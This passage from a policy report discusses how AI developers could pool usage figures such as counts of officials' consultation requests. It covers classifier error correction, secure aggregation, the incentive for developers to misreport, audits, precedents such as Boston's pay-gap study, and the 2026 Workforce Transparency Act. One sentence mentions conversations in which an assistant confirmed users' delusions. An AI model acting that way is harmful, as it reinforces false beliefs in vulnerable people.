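A correct sum can be misleading if the developers counted different things. Suppose developers A and B each have 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are consultation requests. A's model recognizes 90% of the requests and wrongly counts one in 20,000 of the other conversations. B's model recognizes 60% and wrongly counts one in 100,000. A will report about 1,400 requests and B about 700, although officials use the two assistants equally.

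If the error rates are known, a statistician can correct for them. Let $r$ be the reported share, $s$ the proportion of genuine requests that the model recognizes, and $f$ the proportion of other conversations that it counts by mistake. The true share is then

$$t = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

For both developers, this gives 1 in 10,000. But measuring B's $f$ from even ten mistakes would take about a million conversations with known answers. Checking a few hundred of the conversations that B's model had counted would be easier, but somebody would need permission to read them. Testing on a public collection avoids the need for permission but can mislead, as Anthropic found in its 2026 pilot.

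Developers could remove much of the difference by all using the same model to answer the questions. They probably wouldn't want a rival's model reading their users' conversations, but each could run the same freely downloadable model on its own servers. They would have to keep using one version even after better models came out, or run the old and new versions side by side for a few months to see how much of any change in the figures came from the switch.

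They would also need an exact question, such as *"Is the user, acting for a public body, asking the assistant both to summarize comments from the public and to write replies to them? Yes, no, or can't tell."* The instructions would have to specify the answer for borderline cases, including consultants hired by a council, students practising on old letters, and officials who ask for the two tasks in separate conversations. Someone would have to translate the question and instructions and test them in each language.

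The samples would have to match too. If A included its business customers and B left them out, the pooled figure would be hard to interpret, and it would jump if B later included them. All the developers should cover the same dates and count each account once. An official who uses both assistants would still be counted twice. To remove such duplicates, the developers would have to match their users, which would put privacy at much greater risk than adding up two counts.

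### Reasons to withhold or shade a figure

Secure aggregation makes lying unusually attractive. If B submits 100 when its true count is 300, the published total falls from 500 to 300. A and C get a false figure, but B can add back the missing 200 to recover the true total. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes the same weakness in the training of shared models, where masking hides each contribution, so a participant can submit false values with little risk of detection.

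A developer might want a low figure for conversations in which its assistant confirmed delusions, or a high one for work it hopes to sell to councils. It might be able to get either without lying, by choosing a sample from a holiday week, wording a question narrowly or leaving out a troublesome product. Each choice might look reasonable to an outsider.

A developer could also decline to take part. Suppose three equally large developers have rates of 1, 2 and 9 troubling conversations per 10,000, which gives a pooled rate of 4. If the developer with the highest rate withdraws, the pooled rate falls to 1.5, even though neither of the other two has improved. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that voluntary reporting can suffer from this kind of selection.

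Audits would deter some false reports. Each developer could give the collector a cryptographic commitment to its count, which hides the count but stops the developer from changing it later. Each year, an auditor could choose a few developers at random, have them reveal their counts, and rerun the agreed program on their records. If a developer has a one in ten chance of being audited and an audit always detects a lie, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the developer could gain by lying. The auditor's independence also matters, since Stein and colleagues note that monitoring paid for by an industry can be poor without the right incentives.

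A legal duty to report would stop developers from opting out of the pool. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply particular data. They add that such powers work well only if officials know enough to ask for the right data. Here, officials would have to suspect that unread letters were a problem before they could ask developers to count them.

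### Industries that already pool data

| Arrangement | What it collects | What contributors get back |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a US programme | Flight data and confidential safety reports from airlines | Warnings of industry-wide risks, and a comparison of each airline with the average |
| Boston's study of the gender pay gap | Employers' pay data by sex, ethnicity and type of job | Pay gaps for all participating employers together |
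| Firefox's private measurements | Numbers about how people use the browser | Nothing directly; the totals help Mozilla improve the browser |
| Google's Private Join and Compute | One company's list of people who saw an advertisement and another's list of purchases | The number of people on both lists and how much they spent |
| Payment data at Britain's Office for National Statistics | Aggregated figures from payment companies | Published statistics |

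The aviation programme shows that competitors will entrust sensitive records to an independent body. MITRE, a non-profit, combines the data, and the rules restrict using them to punish airlines. But an accident at one airline frightens passengers away from all of them, so airlines have a common interest in finding dangers. Developers have less reason to cooperate on consultation summaries, which they sell.

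Boston's study is the closest match to the three developers' situation. Employers didn't want to show their payrolls to each other or to the city, so researchers at Boston University had each employer mask its figures before they were added up. More than 100 employers took part in 2017, and pay data are at least as sensitive as usage counts, which suggests that companies can be persuaded to trust the mathematics. But the study had many employers reporting infrequently, so any one employer's figures were harder to work out than one developer's would be if three developers reported every month.

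Firefox splits each number into two random-looking parts and sends them to two servers run by different organizations. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and only the two sums together reveal the total. The browser also proves that its number is within a permitted range, without revealing the number. This stops one browser from reporting a million visits to a page, but it wouldn't stop B from reporting 100 requests, because 100 is a plausible number.

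Statistics offices have long dealt with contributors who subtract their own figures from a total. Under one common rule, an office withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure too closely. In the example, A knows that B had at most 380 requests, which is 27% above B's true count, so an office that required an error of at least 15% would publish the total of 500. The rule assumes that A and C don't share their figures, which is much riskier to assume with only a few developers in the market than with thousands of shops.

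### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have proposed a shared body that would supply usage figures to AI instances. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names infrastructure for sharing insights as one of the main challenges in tracking how people use AI, but doesn't design any. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends that providers voluntarily share signs of unusual activity with independent monitors, as financial companies do with signs of fraud. That would help with incidents such as the spam network, but not with the officials in this case, who are doing nothing unusual.

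OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning an industry standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modeled on the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its focus is safety, and there seems to have been no public mention of usage statistics. It could agree on common questions, but it would be a poor choice to collect or check the answers because the three largest contributors would run it.

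The nearest thing to a pooled feed is the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced on 30 April. Developers and their large customers could voluntarily send the Labor Department figures on how AI use divides among broad types of task, by region and age group and over time. The figures would have to be at least 91 days old. The department would combine them in a public database without attributing any to a particular contributor.

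The bill deals with several of the obstacles. Developers would send figures to the government rather than to each other, the delay would be close to the old three-month standard, and the department would issue guidance on common definitions. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. Once the data were public, any developer could put them in its instances' contexts without needing an agreement with rivals.

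The bill does little to prevent false or missing figures. Government agencies could not treat a company worse for choosing not to take part, and companies would have to leave out anything their contracts with customers protect. The department could ask a court for an order against a contributor that knowingly misrepresented its data, but the bill includes no fines or audits. It also sets no minimum number of contributors, so if only two or three took part, they could easily learn about each other's figures by subtraction. The bill seems to have had no committee vote by mid-September.

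Other bills approach the subject through employers. The AWARE Act, which Representative Tim Walberg introduced in June, would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics compile figures on AI use at work, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI*. A New York bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in August would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Unlike developers, employers can describe what happens after a conversation ends, but a duty on private employers wouldn't cover town halls.

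The Workforce Transparency Act in its present form would miss them too, because it mentions categories as broad as "writing" and "research", and a request to answer objections would be grouped with millions of emails and essays. But the Labor Secretary would set the categories after inviting public comments, so an association of councils or a researcher could ask for one on correspondence between public bodies and residents.
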